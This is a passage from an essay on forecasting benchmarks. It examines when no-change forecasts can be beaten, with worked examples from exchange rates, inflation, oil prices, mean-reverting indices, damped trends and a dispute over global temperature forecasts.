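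The other effects are not equally reliable. Only 2.4% of the ratios came from daily or weekly data, and the benefit of such data was no longer statistically significant when Jackson and Magkonis used ordinary regression and allowed for the similarity of results within a study. The effects of parity models and longer horizons remained significant. The 8,413 errors are far from independent, since most of them concern the same few currencies after 1973. Studies in the most prestigious journals reported ratios about 3% lower than the others. Jackson and Magkonis interpret this as publication bias, which would mean the published average overstates the models' accuracy. But better journals may also publish better forecasts, and the regression can't separate the two explanations.

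### Inflation

Inflation is a harder case for persistence, because no market exists where traders would remove a predictable change. Many economists forecast it with a Phillips curve, a relationship in which inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compared such forecasts with a naive forecast that US inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. It tested a textbook model, two more elaborate models and the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. Over the 15 years before the paper, none was more accurate than the naive forecast, and none did better than a coin toss at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

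The result did not depend on one badly chosen equation. Stock and Watson's survey *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* reports that Atkeson and Ohanian tried 264 specifications, with three measures of inflation, two measures of economic activity and various lags. The ratio of each specification's RMSE to that of the naive forecast ranged from 0.99 to 1.94. Compared with the naive forecast, the best specification therefore had about 2% less squared error, and the worst had nearly four times as much.

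Atkeson and Ohanian's contributions included a stricter baseline. Earlier researchers had mostly compared Phillips curves with an autoregression, which forecasts inflation from its own recent changes using estimated coefficients. Against that baseline, a forecast using unemployment had an RMSE ratio of 0.89 in 1970–1983 and 1.01 in 1984–1996, so Phillips curves seemed to have lost their advantage without becoming especially inaccurate. After 1984, the naive forecast was considerably more accurate than the autoregression, so Phillips curves did worse against it.

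Later work confirmed Atkeson and Ohanian's result for the period they studied, but showed that it did not hold reliably in other periods. Stock and Watson report that Phillips curves beat the naive forecast in 1977–1984, and that the naive forecast did badly in 1979–1983, when inflation surged and then fell steeply. Phillips curves also beat the naive forecast in 1993–2000 for one measure of consumer prices. Over 1983–2007, forecasts that combined many economic indicators had RMSEs 0.88 to 0.95 times that of the naive forecast.

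The best baseline also depends on the horizon. For inflation excluding food and energy from 1995 to 2007, the naive forecast was the most accurate at four quarters, but a constant forecast of 2% did better at eight, as one would expect of a series that returns to a stable mean. However, the 2% was chosen in retrospect, so nobody has shown that a forecaster in 1995 would have picked it.

Stock and Watson conclude that Phillips curve forecasts work in some episodes and not in others, and that since about 1985 they have not on average beaten the best forecasts that use past inflation alone. I find this broader conclusion more convincing than the original one because it doesn't depend on a single naive forecast that suited a calm period. But a span such as 1990–2003 contains only 14 separate one-year forecasts, and a ratio of two error variances from 14 cases is very imprecise, so some of the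 apparent rise and fall in the performance of Phillips curves may be chance.

### Oil prices and the choice of last value

Economists usually measure the real price of oil as a monthly average of daily prices, adjusted for inflation, so the obvious no-change forecast is last month's average. For several years, models seemed to beat it. Baumeister and Kilian reported in *Realtime Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* that models using only data available at the time reduced squared error by as much as 25% one month ahead and 24% three months ahead.

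A monthly average is out of date on the day it becomes known. Suppose oil starts the month at $64, rises steadily to $76 and averages $70. Someone who believes future changes are unpredictable should expect a price near $76 next month rather than $70. A model that uses the latest price will therefore beat a forecast based on the monthly average, even if the model cannot predict later changes.

The size of this advantage follows from the definition of a random walk. Let each daily step have a variance of σ², and let the month have n trading days, so that the price changes over a whole month with a variance of nσ². The first step of the coming month affects all n daily prices in its average, the second affects n − 1 of them, and the last affects only one. The error of a forecast that uses the last daily price is the sum of these steps, each multiplied by the share of the month that it affects.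 Its variance is

σ²(1² + 2² + … + n²)/n² ≈ nσ²/3

or about one third of a month's variance. The last monthly average has the same error plus the gap between that average and the closing price. The gap is also a weighted sum of daily steps, this time from the month just ended, with a variance of

σ²(1² + 2² + … + (n − 1)²)/n² ≈ nσ²/3

The two parts are independent, so their variances add up to about two thirds of a month's variance. Kunst and Franses give equivalent formulas for forecasts of annual totals from data within the year.

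With very many trading days, using the last daily price as the forecast would halve the squared error. With 21 days, the exact sums give a reduction of 46%. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, a Bank of Canada paper by Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), reports a similar improvement of up to 45% for monthly or quarterly averages.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. Each additional month adds a full month's variance to both forecasts, while the gap between them stays the same. For a random walk with 21 trading days a month, the squared errors as multiples of a month's variance are:

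| Horizon | Last monthly average | Last daily price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.67 | 0.36 | 46% |
| 3 months | 2.67 | 2.36 | 12% |
| 6 months | 5.67 | 5.36 | 5% |
| 12 months | 11.67 | 11.36 | 3% |

If oil prices were a random walk, a model that reduced the squared error of the monthly average by 25% one month ahead would still have a squared error 40% larger than a forecast equal to the last daily price. The 24% reduction three months ahead is harder to dismiss, because averaging accounts for only 12% at that horizon.

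The models did poorly in tests on actual prices. Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, found that the end-of-month price was a significantly more accurate forecast than the monthly average up to a year ahead. One month ahead, every existing forecast that had beaten the monthly average was worse than the end-of-month price. Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025), in *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, repeated Baumeister and Kilian's work with the stricter end-of-month baseline and found no consistently significant improvement at short horizons. The newer vector autoregressions that Baumeister and colleagues published in 2022 also failed to beat the end-of-month price significantly at horizons under a year. For those models, the choice of baseline could change the outcome of the usual test of equal accuracy up to 18 months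 ahead, even though the difference in squared error is tiny by then.

Futures prices performed better. A futures price is the price traders agree on now for delivery at a later date, so it can serve as a forecast without a model. In *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, only forecasts from futures significantly beat the end-of-month price, and only at horizons longer than six months. Ellwanger and Snudden report in *Futures prices are useful predictors of the spot price of crude oil* that futures were significantly more accurate than no change from one to five years ahead when the test period extended beyond 2014. The result was strongest at horizons beyond two years.

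The same paper reports that end-of-month futures prices reduced squared error by 40% one month ahead, but compared with using the monthly average as the forecast. If prices followed a random walk, using the latest price instead of the average would reduce squared error by 46%, so the 40% is no evidence that futures traders can foresee the next month. The evidence for futures is much more persuasive at horizons of a year or more, where averaging accounts for 3% or less.

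Models have since done better against this benchmark by using daily prices too. *Carpe diem* (Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2026) reports the first model-based forecasts to beat the end-of-month price at short horizons. One way to build such a forecast is to estimate a model on daily data, forecast every day of the target month and average the results. In *Seize the Last Day*, Snudden proposes estimating the model on end-of-month values instead and using its forecasts for the monthly average. This method is simpler, and its accuracy rivals that of the daily method.

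Some of the models in *Carpe diem* had almost half the error of existing models that use monthly averages. Under a random walk, forecasting no change from the last daily price would also nearly halve the existing models' squared error. The gain over this stricter baseline is probably much smaller, but it is more important because only that gain requires some ability to predict price changes.

The same problem affects research on exchange rates. Meese and Rogoff knew about it, and used rates from single days for the mark, pound and yen. For the trade-weighted dollar they had only averages of daily rates, which made persistence easier to beat, but the models still failed to beat it. McCarthy and Snudden (2025), in *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, found 19 later papers that forecast averages of effective exchange rates, which measure a currency against those of several trading partners.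 Whenever those papers compared a model with a naive forecast, they used the last average as the naive forecast. Jackson and Magkonis pooled five of the 19 in their own study, including one on purchasing power parity, so a lenient baseline may account for part of the advantage they found for parity models.

McCarthy and Snudden then constructed daily effective exchange rates and tested forecasts against the last daily value. For exchange rates between two currencies, models that used recent data beat the last monthly average almost everywhere, but there was little evidence that they could beat the last daily rate. For effective exchange rates, the models beat even the last daily value in up to half of the countries, so these rates do not seem to follow a random walk.

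### Smoothed, revised and late indices

Many published indices are moving averages, which create a similar problem. Suppose an index averages the last three monthly readings, which were 40, 46 and 52, so it stands at 46. If the next reading is also 52, the index will rise to 50 because the 40 drops out. Anyone who can see the monthly readings can predict this rise without knowing anything about the future.

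If a smoothed index is the three-month average of readings that follow a random walk with step variance σ², persistence of the index has an expected squared error of σ²/3 one month ahead. Assuming that the next monthly reading will equal the last one reduces this error to σ²/9, a gain of 67% over persistence, even though changes in the readings are unpredictable. The right no-change forecast therefore holds the latest reading constant and recalculates the index. A forecaster who has only the smoothed index can often recover some of the underlying readings from its past changes.

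An average can still be a better "last value" than the latest observation. The naive forecast of Atkeson and Ohanian is an average over four quarters, and it did well because inflation in a single quarter contains a lot of temporary noise. Suppose the underlying rate of inflation moves by a random step each quarter, and each quarterly figure also contains independent noise. Replacing the latest figure with the average of the last four adds 0.875 times the step variance to the squared error of a forecast for the coming year, because the average is out of date, but removes 0.75 times the noise variance. The average is therefore better if the noise variance is more than about 1.2 times the step variance. Daily oil prices contain little noise of this kind, so the latest price is better.

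Seasonally adjusted data can also contain information that forecasters did not have at the time, because common methods estimate the adjustment for a month partly from later months. Meese and Rogoff therefore used unadjusted data and re-estimated the seasonal pattern at each forecast date.

Revisions raise the same issue. Statistical agencies often change a figure for months or years after they first publish it. To repeat a forecast fairly, an analyst needs the right vintage, which Garratt, Vahey and Zhang (2018) define as the historical series that forecasters could observe at a particular time. Suppose an agency first reports an index at 100 for June and later revises it to 103, and the final figure for July is 104. A persistence forecast made before the revision would have missed by 4 points, but a test on the revised series would show a miss of only 1 point because it uses a June figure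 that forecasters didn't yet have.

Revised data can also make a model look more accurate than it is, and the effect can be much larger. *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* examines forecasts that use the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Agencies and economists revise their estimates of this gap heavily. Many versions of the gap seemed useful for predicting inflation when calculated from revised estimates, but most of that predictive ability disappeared with the estimates available at the time. A comparison that uses revised inputs for the model but first-release values for persistence would be doubly unfair to persistence.

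Late publication lengthens the real horizon of a persistence forecast. If an agency publishes each monthly index a month late, a forecaster predicting next month's value has to carry the last known figure forward two months. For a random walk, this doubles the squared error. A competitor who can infer the current month's value from timelier data, such as daily prices, would halve the squared error relative to persistence without any insight into the coming month.

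Such a gain helps someone who needs the number early, but it comes from measuring the present rather than predicting the future. An analyst can separate the two by reporting a second no-change forecast that starts from the best estimate of the current value that timely data allow. The model's other inputs should also include only data that had been published when the forecast was made. McCarthy and Snudden, for example, accounted for the usual publication delays in consumer prices and trade weights when they reconstructed what forecasters could have known.

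## The case for a return to the mean

Many indices tend to return to a typical level, such as the normal temperature for the time of year. Persistence loses accuracy on these indices because it carries temporary deviations forward. It is hard to beat when an index has no such level.

Suppose the index has a stable mean and a variance of σ². By the definition of variance, the historical-mean forecast has an expected squared error of σ² at every horizon. Persistence has an expected squared error of 2(1 − ρ_h)σ², which gives a level R-squared of 2ρ_h − 1, so it is more accurate than the mean only when ρ_h is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.4, the last value still carries some information about the future, but repeating it is less accurate than forecasting the mean.

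In a monthly index with ρ_h = 0.9^h, deviations shrink by an average of 10% a month. Six months ahead, ρ_h is 0.53 and persistence has an expected squared error of 0.94σ². Seven months ahead, ρ_h is 0.48, the error is 1.04σ², and the historical mean is more accurate. Because the decline is geometric, ρ_h reaches 0.5 at the half-life of a deviation, which is 6.6 months here, and persistence beats the historical mean only at shorter horizons.

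As ρ_h approaches zero, the squared error of persistence levels off at 2σ², so its RMSE cannot exceed √2 times that of the historical mean. ECMWF (2015), a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives the same limit for weather models, because at long range a realistic model still produces storms and calm spells, but no longer at the right times.

### Blending the last value with the mean

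A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two. A blended forecast keeps a share w of the current deviation:

Forecast = mean + w × (last value − mean)

A weight of 1 gives persistence, and a weight of 0 gives the historical mean. The expected squared error is

σ²(1 − 2wρ_h + w²) = σ²[(1 − ρ_h²) + (w − ρ_h)²]

Only the last term depends on w, and it is zero when w equals ρ_h. The best blend is therefore

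Forecast = ρ_h × last value + (1 − ρ_h) × mean

with an expected squared error of (1 − ρ_h²)σ². If the mean is 50, the last value is 60 and ρ_h is 0.53, the forecast is 55.3.

Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, derive the same formula and treat persistence and the historical mean as its two extremes. The idea is much older. According to Murphy's *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists had shown some 30 years before 1992 that the blend is more accurate than either forecast alone. For the index with ρ_h = 0.9^h, the expected squared errors as multiples of σ² are:

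| Horizon (months) | ρ_h | Persistence | Historical mean | Best blend | Blend's gain over persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 14% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 23% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 24 | 0.08 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 46% |

The blend is most useful around the half-life, where persistence and the historical mean are about equally inaccurate. It is almost the same as persistence one month ahead and as the mean two years ahead.

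Any weight w between 2ρ_h − 1 and 1 beats persistence, so the weight doesn't have to be exact. If ρ_h is 0.8, for example, the range is 0.6 to 1. Seasonal climate forecasters have therefore used simple fixed rules. Barnston et al. (2010) describe forecasts in which sea-surface temperature anomalies outside the tropics fade with a fixed half-life of about two months, leaving 37% of last month's anomaly after three months.

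An older value can add information if the autocorrelation doesn't fall by a constant percentage with each added period of lag. Voyant and colleagues propose a blend that also uses the value from h periods before the last one. The older value gets no weight when ρ_2h equals ρ_h², as it does for the index in the table. In their tests, mostly on solar radiation, this method and a combination of several simple forecasts gave the best results.

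### How much of a gain reversion can explain

Dividing the blend's squared error by that of persistence gives its R-squared gain over persistence:

1 − (1 − ρ_h²) ÷ (2(1 − ρ_h)) = (1 − ρ_h) ÷ 2

This gain approaches 50% as the horizon grows, although by then the last value barely helps predict the outcome. Two years ahead, the blend in the table removes 46% of persistence's squared error but has a level R-squared of only 0.006, so nearly all of the gain comes from not repeating an old deviation from the mean.

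A large gain over persistence at a long horizon may therefore reflect only the index's return to its mean. On this index, a model with a 40% gain two years ahead would be less accurate than the blend. The same gain six months ahead would be a real achievement, with 22% less squared error than the blend, and one month ahead it would be extraordinary.

If ρ_h is positive, a gain above 50% needs an explanation other than the blend. In an index that moves in regular cycles, a high value tends to precede a low one half a cycle later, so ρ_h is negative at that horizon and the blend itself can gain more than 50%.

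### A test on real exchange rates

The real exchange rate is the nominal rate adjusted for differences in price levels. If purchasing power parity holds in the long run, the real rate should return to a mean, and a blend should beat persistence. Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek (2016), in *Real Exchange Rate Forecasting and PPP*, tested this with monthly effective rates for nine currencies from January 1975 to March 2012. The currencies were the euro, the yen, the pound, the Swiss franc, the Mexican peso, and the US, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand dollars.

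The mean-reversion forecast assumes that half of any deviation from the mean disappears in five years. The mean is the average of the latest 15 years, and a forecast h months ahead gives the current deviation a weight of 0.5^(h/60). The half-life came from the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who had concluded from studies of more than a century of data that deviations take three to five years to halve. His range relied on data from before 1990, when the test forecasts start, so the test period did not influence the choice.

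The half-life forecast beat the random walk for seven of the nine currencies, the exceptions being the Australian and Canadian dollars. Averaged over all nine, its squared error was 3% lower at one year, 9% lower at two years and 23% lower at five. The five-year result was statistically significant for six currencies. One month ahead, the two forecasts were almost equally accurate, and the half-life forecast got the direction right only half the time, compared with 67% at five years.

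These gains are close to what the blend formula gives. With a half-life of five years, ρ_h is 0.76 at two years and 0.50 at five, so the expected gains are 12% and 25%. (This calculation does not come from the paper.) But the formula assumes that the forecaster knows the true mean, and 15 years is a short time to measure the mean of such a slow-moving series. Accounting for this makes the expected gains much smaller, so the close match is partly luck.

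The 3% gain at one year is weak evidence for mean reversion. The test used monthly averages as its baseline, the lenient choice that McCarthy and Snudden criticised. If the series were a random walk, a forecast using the last daily value would beat that baseline by the same 3% at one year. This effect is too small to explain the gains at two and five years.

Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek (2018), in *Exchange rate forecasting on a napkin*, instead used end-of-month exchange rates to forecast ten currencies against the US dollar, with data up to May 2017 and an assumed half-life of three years. Under their rule, a tenth of the deviation disappears in six months, a fifth in one year and half in three years, so a forecaster can apply it by hand. Squaring their RMSE ratios and averaging over the ten currencies gives gains over the random walk of 3% at six months, 18% at two years and 37% at five years.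 The blend formula gives 19% at two years and 34% at five.

They also forecast ordinary exchange rates, which the models of Meese and Rogoff had failed to predict better than a random walk. They assumed that relative price levels stay the same and only the exchange rate adjusts. Five years ahead, these forecasts had RMSEs 11% to 32% below that of the random walk for all ten currencies. The ten results are not independent, because every pair includes the dollar, and one long swing in the dollar could have improved all the forecasts.

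### Why estimating the speed of reversion made forecasts worse

Assuming a half-life may seem cruder than estimating it from the data. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues tried both. The estimated version has the same form as the half-life forecast, but it takes both the mean and the speed of reversion from a regression on the latest 15 years. The table shows squared error as a multiple of the random walk's, averaged over the nine currencies:

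| Half-life | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, assumed | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 3 years, assumed | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 5 years, assumed | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 10 years, assumed | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Estimated | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.92 |

Half-lives of three, five and ten years all beat persistence, as expected given the wide range of weights that do so. The estimated version was worse than the random walk at horizons of one and two years, and at five years its gain was only about a third of that from the five-year half-life.

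To explain this, Ca' Zorzi and colleagues split the expected squared error in two. One part comes from future shocks, which no forecaster can avoid. The other comes from using the wrong mean or the wrong speed. For a true half-life of five years and 15 years of monthly data, their formulas give these amounts, as multiples of the variance of the series:

| Source of squared error | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
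|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, in every forecast | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Added by persistence | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Added by the half-life forecast | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Added by the estimated version | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Persistence is wrong in principle because it assumes that deviations never shrink. But this mistake adds less forecast error than estimating two coefficients from so little data. The half-life forecast estimates only the mean, and at horizons under five years it gives that estimate less weight than the last value.

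The speed of reversion is hard to estimate because the series reverts slowly. A five-year half-life means that 98.85% of a deviation remains after one month. With 15 years of data, the standard error of this figure is about 1.1 percentage points. The half-life is two and a half years if the figure is one standard error lower, and more than two centuries if it is one standard error higher. The actual estimates were just as erratic. Only about 7% of the half-life estimates for the euro and the US dollar fell between three and five years, and a fifth of the estimates for the Canadian dollar implied that deviations would grow.

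Ca' Zorzi and colleagues also tried a compromise, taking the five-year half-life as a starting assumption and letting the data adjust it, but this did not help much. For six of the nine currencies, the one-month error rose steadily as they gave the data more weight. The fully estimated version was the best only for the Mexican peso. They point out that Faust and Wright (2013) had similar success with inflation, using a smooth path from the latest figure to a good long-term forecast.

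By the same decomposition, the half-life forecast, with the mean estimated over 15 years, should beat persistence by only 5% at two years and 11% at five. The actual gains were 9% and 23%. If the true half-life were three years, the expected gains would be 11% and 20%, closer to the actual gains. Chance could also explain why the actual gains were larger than expected, because the test covers only about four separate five-year periods.

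### When the mean itself moves

The main objection to mean-reversion forecasts is that the mean may shift. A country that catches up with richer trading partners may end up with a permanently higher real exchange rate. A forecaster who expects a return to the old average will then be wrong for years, while a persistence forecast adapts at once.

A blend can still beat persistence after a moderate shift in the mean. If the forecaster's mean is wrong by d standard deviations of the index, the expected squared error of the best blend rises by (1 − ρ_h)²d²σ². The blend's total error remains below that of persistence at every horizon as long as d is less than 1. The expected squared error of the historical-mean forecast rises by more, the full d²σ².

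Averaging over fewer years lets the estimated mean follow such shifts but makes it noisier. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues therefore repeated their test with 10 and 20 years of data. If the mean had shifted often, the shortest window should have worked best. The ratios below are squared errors divided by the random walk's, averaged over eight currencies. They exclude the Australian dollar because the paper prints identical figures for it at 10 and 20 years, presumably by mistake.

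| Data used | Five-year half-life, 2 years ahead | Five-year half-life, 5 years ahead | Estimated, 2 years ahead | Estimated, 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| 15 years | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 20 years | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Ten years was the worst choice in every column, so noise in the estimates added more to the errors than shifts in the mean did. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 years for these currencies. The test provides weaker evidence about slow shifts, because even with a constant mean, going from 15 to 20 years should lower the five-year ratio of the half-life forecast by only about 0.02, too little to detect here.

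Among 18 further currencies, the half-life forecast was better than the random walk for nine, similar for six and worse for three. At five years ahead, its squared error was 1.7 times the random walk's for Greece, 1.8 times for Taiwan and 3.2 times for Portugal. If a real exchange rate were a pure random walk, the expected ratio would be about 1.25. Portugal's ratio is much higher, so its exchange rate probably moved away from its old average in one direction for years, and a trend forecast tends to do better in that situation.

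One response is to let the mean depend on the economy. Ca' Zorzi, Anaya Longaric and Rubaszek compared a fixed mean with an equilibrium that moves with income per head, net foreign assets and the ratio of export to import prices in *The predictive power of equilibrium exchange rate models* (2021). Across ten major currencies, 69% of a deviation from the moving equilibrium disappeared within three years, compared with 56% for the fixed mean. Those percentages were calculated with hindsight, but both versions also beat the random walk for the euro and the US dollar in out-of-sample forecasts from 1995 to 2020. For the other currencies, forecasts based on an equilibrium rate beat the random walk only about half the time at short horizons.

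Bakker (2024), in *A Hybrid Model of Exchange Rate Dynamics*, instead treats the exchange rate as the sum of a part that reverts and a trend that wanders unpredictably. This changes how the gain over persistence depends on the horizon. Let s² be the variance of the reverting part and q the variance of the yearly steps in the trend. If the forecaster can tell the two parts apart, the gain h years ahead is

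(1 − ρ_h)²s² ÷ (2(1 − ρ_h)s² + hq)

where ρ_h is the autocorrelation of the reverting part alone. With a half-life of three years and q equal to a tenth of s², the gain is 8% at one year, 29% at ten years and 17% at forty. It peaks at intermediate horizons because the wandering trend eventually dominates the errors of both forecasts.

Bakker (2025) found this pattern in data for nine economies with floating currencies from 2000 to 2024, and reports improvements over the random walk of up to 49% at medium horizons. The 49% figure is the best result, not a typical one, and 25 years of data contain only five separate five-year periods.

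## The case for continuing the trend

Some indices move in one direction for so long that neither the last value nor the past average predicts future values well. A trend forecast accounts for this movement, but the forecaster has to estimate the rate of change from limited data, and the effect of any error in that estimate grows with the forecast horizon.

### When an estimated drift is worth using

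For a random walk with drift δ and shock variance σ², adding a drift estimated from the last T changes beats persistence only if δ² is greater than σ²/T, as the case for no change showed. The horizon has no effect on which forecast wins, but it has a large effect on the margin. The expected squared error of the trend forecast, as a multiple of persistence's, is

(1 + h/T) ÷ (1 + hδ²/σ²)

With 25 past changes, this gives:

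| Horizon | Drift of 0.3σ | Drift of 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.50 |

A drift of 0.3σ is worth estimating once the forecaster has 12 past changes, but a drift of 0.1σ requires more than 100, which is over a century of annual data.

The forecaster doesn't know the true drift, and a useful drift can be hard to see. With a drift of 0.3σ, about one index in 15 would end 25 periods lower than it started. The usual test of statistical significance would detect the drift only about three times in ten, so a forecaster who insists on a significant trend will often reject one that would have improved the forecasts.

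Using only part of the estimated drift is safer. The best share is δ² ÷ (δ² + σ²/T), by the same reasoning that gives the best weight in a blend of the last value and the mean. For the stronger drift, the share is 69%, and the error ratio ten periods ahead falls from 0.74 to 0.67. For the weaker drift, the share is 20%, which turns a 27% loss into a gain of about 2%. These gains are upper limits, because calculating the exact share requires knowing δ.

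### Momentum, and why a trend should fade

In a random walk with drift, the underlying rate of change never varies, so changes from long ago are as informative as recent ones. Other indices have momentum, meaning that a large rise tends to precede another rise, but the effect wears off. Suppose that changes average zero and that each one has a correlation of φ with the one before. The best forecast is then φ times the last change for the next change, φ² times the last change for the one after that, and so on.

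A simple trend forecast repeats the last change in full every period. Let c be the last change, v the variance of a change, and S the sum of the next h changes. Persistence has an error of size S, and the simple trend forecast has an error of size S − hc. The expected value of S × c is v(φ + φ² + … + φ^h), so the trend forecast reduces the expected squared error by

2hv(φ + φ² + … + φ^h) − h²v

This is positive only if the average of φ, φ², …, φ^h is above one half. For a forecast one period ahead, φ must exceed 0.5. If successive changes have a correlation of 0.4, they are partly predictable, but repeating the last change in full gives a squared error 20% larger than forecasting no change. Adding only 0.4 times the last change gives a squared error 16% smaller than forecasting no change.

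With φ at 0.8, the powers average 0.54 over five periods and 0.49 over six. Repeating the last change therefore beats persistence up to a horizon of five and loses from six onwards. The fading forecast in the table adds φ + φ² + … + φ^h times the last change. Both columns give squared error as a multiple of persistence's:

| Horizon | Last change repeated in full | Fading trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
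| 3 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 0.77 |

If the index stands at 100 after a rise of 5, the fading forecast is 104 for the next period and 107.2 for the one after, and it levels off at 120. The simple trend forecast reaches 120 after four periods and keeps rising.

An index can have both momentum and a lasting drift, δ. In that case, only the part of the last change above or below δ should fade, and the forecast should settle into a steady slope instead of a flat line. If the forecaster lets the whole trend fade, the forecast will fall further behind the index every period.

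### The damped trend method

Real data are noisier than these examples, so a single change is a poor estimate of the current rate. Charles Holt's method of exponential smoothing instead keeps running estimates of the index's level and slope, then extends the slope in a straight line. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a parameter φ that gradually reduces the slope, because Gardner was worried about overestimating demand for repair and maintenance parts, which leads to excess stocks.

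The method works as follows:

1. Predict the next value by adding φ times the current slope to the current level.
2. When the new value arrives, subtract the prediction from it. The difference is the surprise.
3. Set the new level to the prediction plus a share α of the surprise.
4. Set the new slope to φ times the old slope plus αγ times the surprise, where γ controls how fast the slope adapts.
5. Forecast h periods ahead by adding φ + φ² + … + φ^h times the new slope to the new level.

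With a level of 100, a slope of 5, φ = 0.8, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the prediction is 104. If the actual value is 108, the surprise is 4, so the new level is 106 and the new slope is 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8. The forecasts for the next two periods are 109.8 and 112.9, and the path levels off at 125.2.

Gardner and McKenzie chose the three parameters by searching for the values that minimized the squared error of one-period-ahead forecasts on past data. Several familiar forecasts are special cases of this method. With φ at 1, it is Holt's straight line. With φ at 0 there is no trend, and if α is also 1, the forecast is persistence. With α and γ both at 1, the level is the last value and the slope is the last change, so the forecast is the fading forecast for an index with momentum. Values of φ above 1 make the trend accelerate, which Gardner and McKenzie considered probably too dangerous for an automatic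 system.

### Results on the competition data

Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on the 1,001 series from the first M competition, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had compared 21 automatic forecasting methods. The series were yearly, quarterly and monthly, and included company sales, economic statistics and population data. Forecasts based on a straight-line trend had typically overshot at long horizons. The table shows the average absolute error as a percentage of the actual value:

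| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Holt's straight line | Holt, as run in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 21.6 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 48.3 |
| All horizons | 16.2 | 18.1 | 22.9 |

(The errors don't rise steadily because the yearly forecasts stop after six periods and the quarterly ones after eight.)

Damping the trend lowered the average error from 18.1% to 16.2%, with most of the benefit at longer horizons. But a bad estimate of the slope can evidently add more error than failing to damp it. The competition had set the starting slope from just four observations. Gardner and McKenzie instead fitted a line through all the data available at the forecast date, and that change alone cut the error of Holt's method from 22.9% to 18.1%.

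Damping reduced the median error only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so it helped mainly by preventing some very large misses. In a subset of 111 series, the fitted φ was below 1 for more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but only about 20% of the yearly series, most of which had strong trends. A rival system that damped every trend had a higher average error at horizons up to 15 periods, because its forecasts fell well short when the trend was strong.

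These figures compare one trend method with another, so they support damping a trend but not using one in the first place. *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (Fildes and Kourentzes, 2011) reports that the damped trend, Holt's linear trend and simple exponential smoothing had all beaten persistence in the forecasting competitions. Simple exponential smoothing has no trend, so part of the damped trend's advantage over persistence must come from smoothing out noise in the last value.

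*Damped trend exponential smoothing*, a later paper by Gardner and McKenzie, interprets φ as a measure of how persistent a trend is. It also cites a 2006 review in which the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong recommended the method. In a dispute soon afterward, Armstrong argued against extrapolating a much better-known trend.

### The dispute over global temperature

Green, Armstrong and Soon argued in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (2009) that the right benchmark for global temperature is no change. They pointed to 800,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, which show large, irregular swings and no obvious trend. They also tested persistence on the UK Hadley Centre's annual global temperature record from 1850 to 2007, using each year's temperature as the forecast for later years. The average absolute error was 0.18 °C at 20 years, 0.24 °C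 at 50 years and less than 0.4 °C at 100 years. They considered these errors so small that even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers.

The ice cores are weak evidence for a global forecast over a few decades. Fildes and Kourentzes note that the cores record local temperatures. Also, a record with no trend over 800,000 years can still contain trends that last a century.

Green and colleagues then compared persistence with a warming rate of 0.03 °C a year, which the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had projected in 1992. They added up the projection's average absolute errors at all horizons and divided by the same sum for persistence, so a ratio below 1 favours the projection. For forecasts of 1992–2008 that all started from the 1991 temperature, the ratio was 0.98. When they also made new forecasts from each later year, it was 0.84. Satellite data gave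 ratios of 1.82 and 0.95 for the same two tests.

Since 17 years is short for a climate forecast, they also applied the rate to 1851–1975, when industrial emissions were already growing. Over that period, the projection's errors were 7.67 times as large as those of persistence. The ratio was 1.45 for horizons of up to ten years and 12.6 for 91 to 100 years.

The 1851–1975 result is a weak test of trend forecasts because it was almost inevitable. A rate of 0.03 °C a year adds 3 °C over a century, and temperatures in that period changed by a few tenths of a degree. The rate was far too steep for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but nobody extrapolating the temperatures of 1880 or 1920 would have arrived at it.

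Fildes and Kourentzes ran a fairer one. They estimated each method only on temperatures up to the forecast date and repeated this for dates from 1938 onwards. Their published test periods overlap, but subtracting one from another gives the average absolute errors, in °C, for three separate sets of ten-year forecasts:

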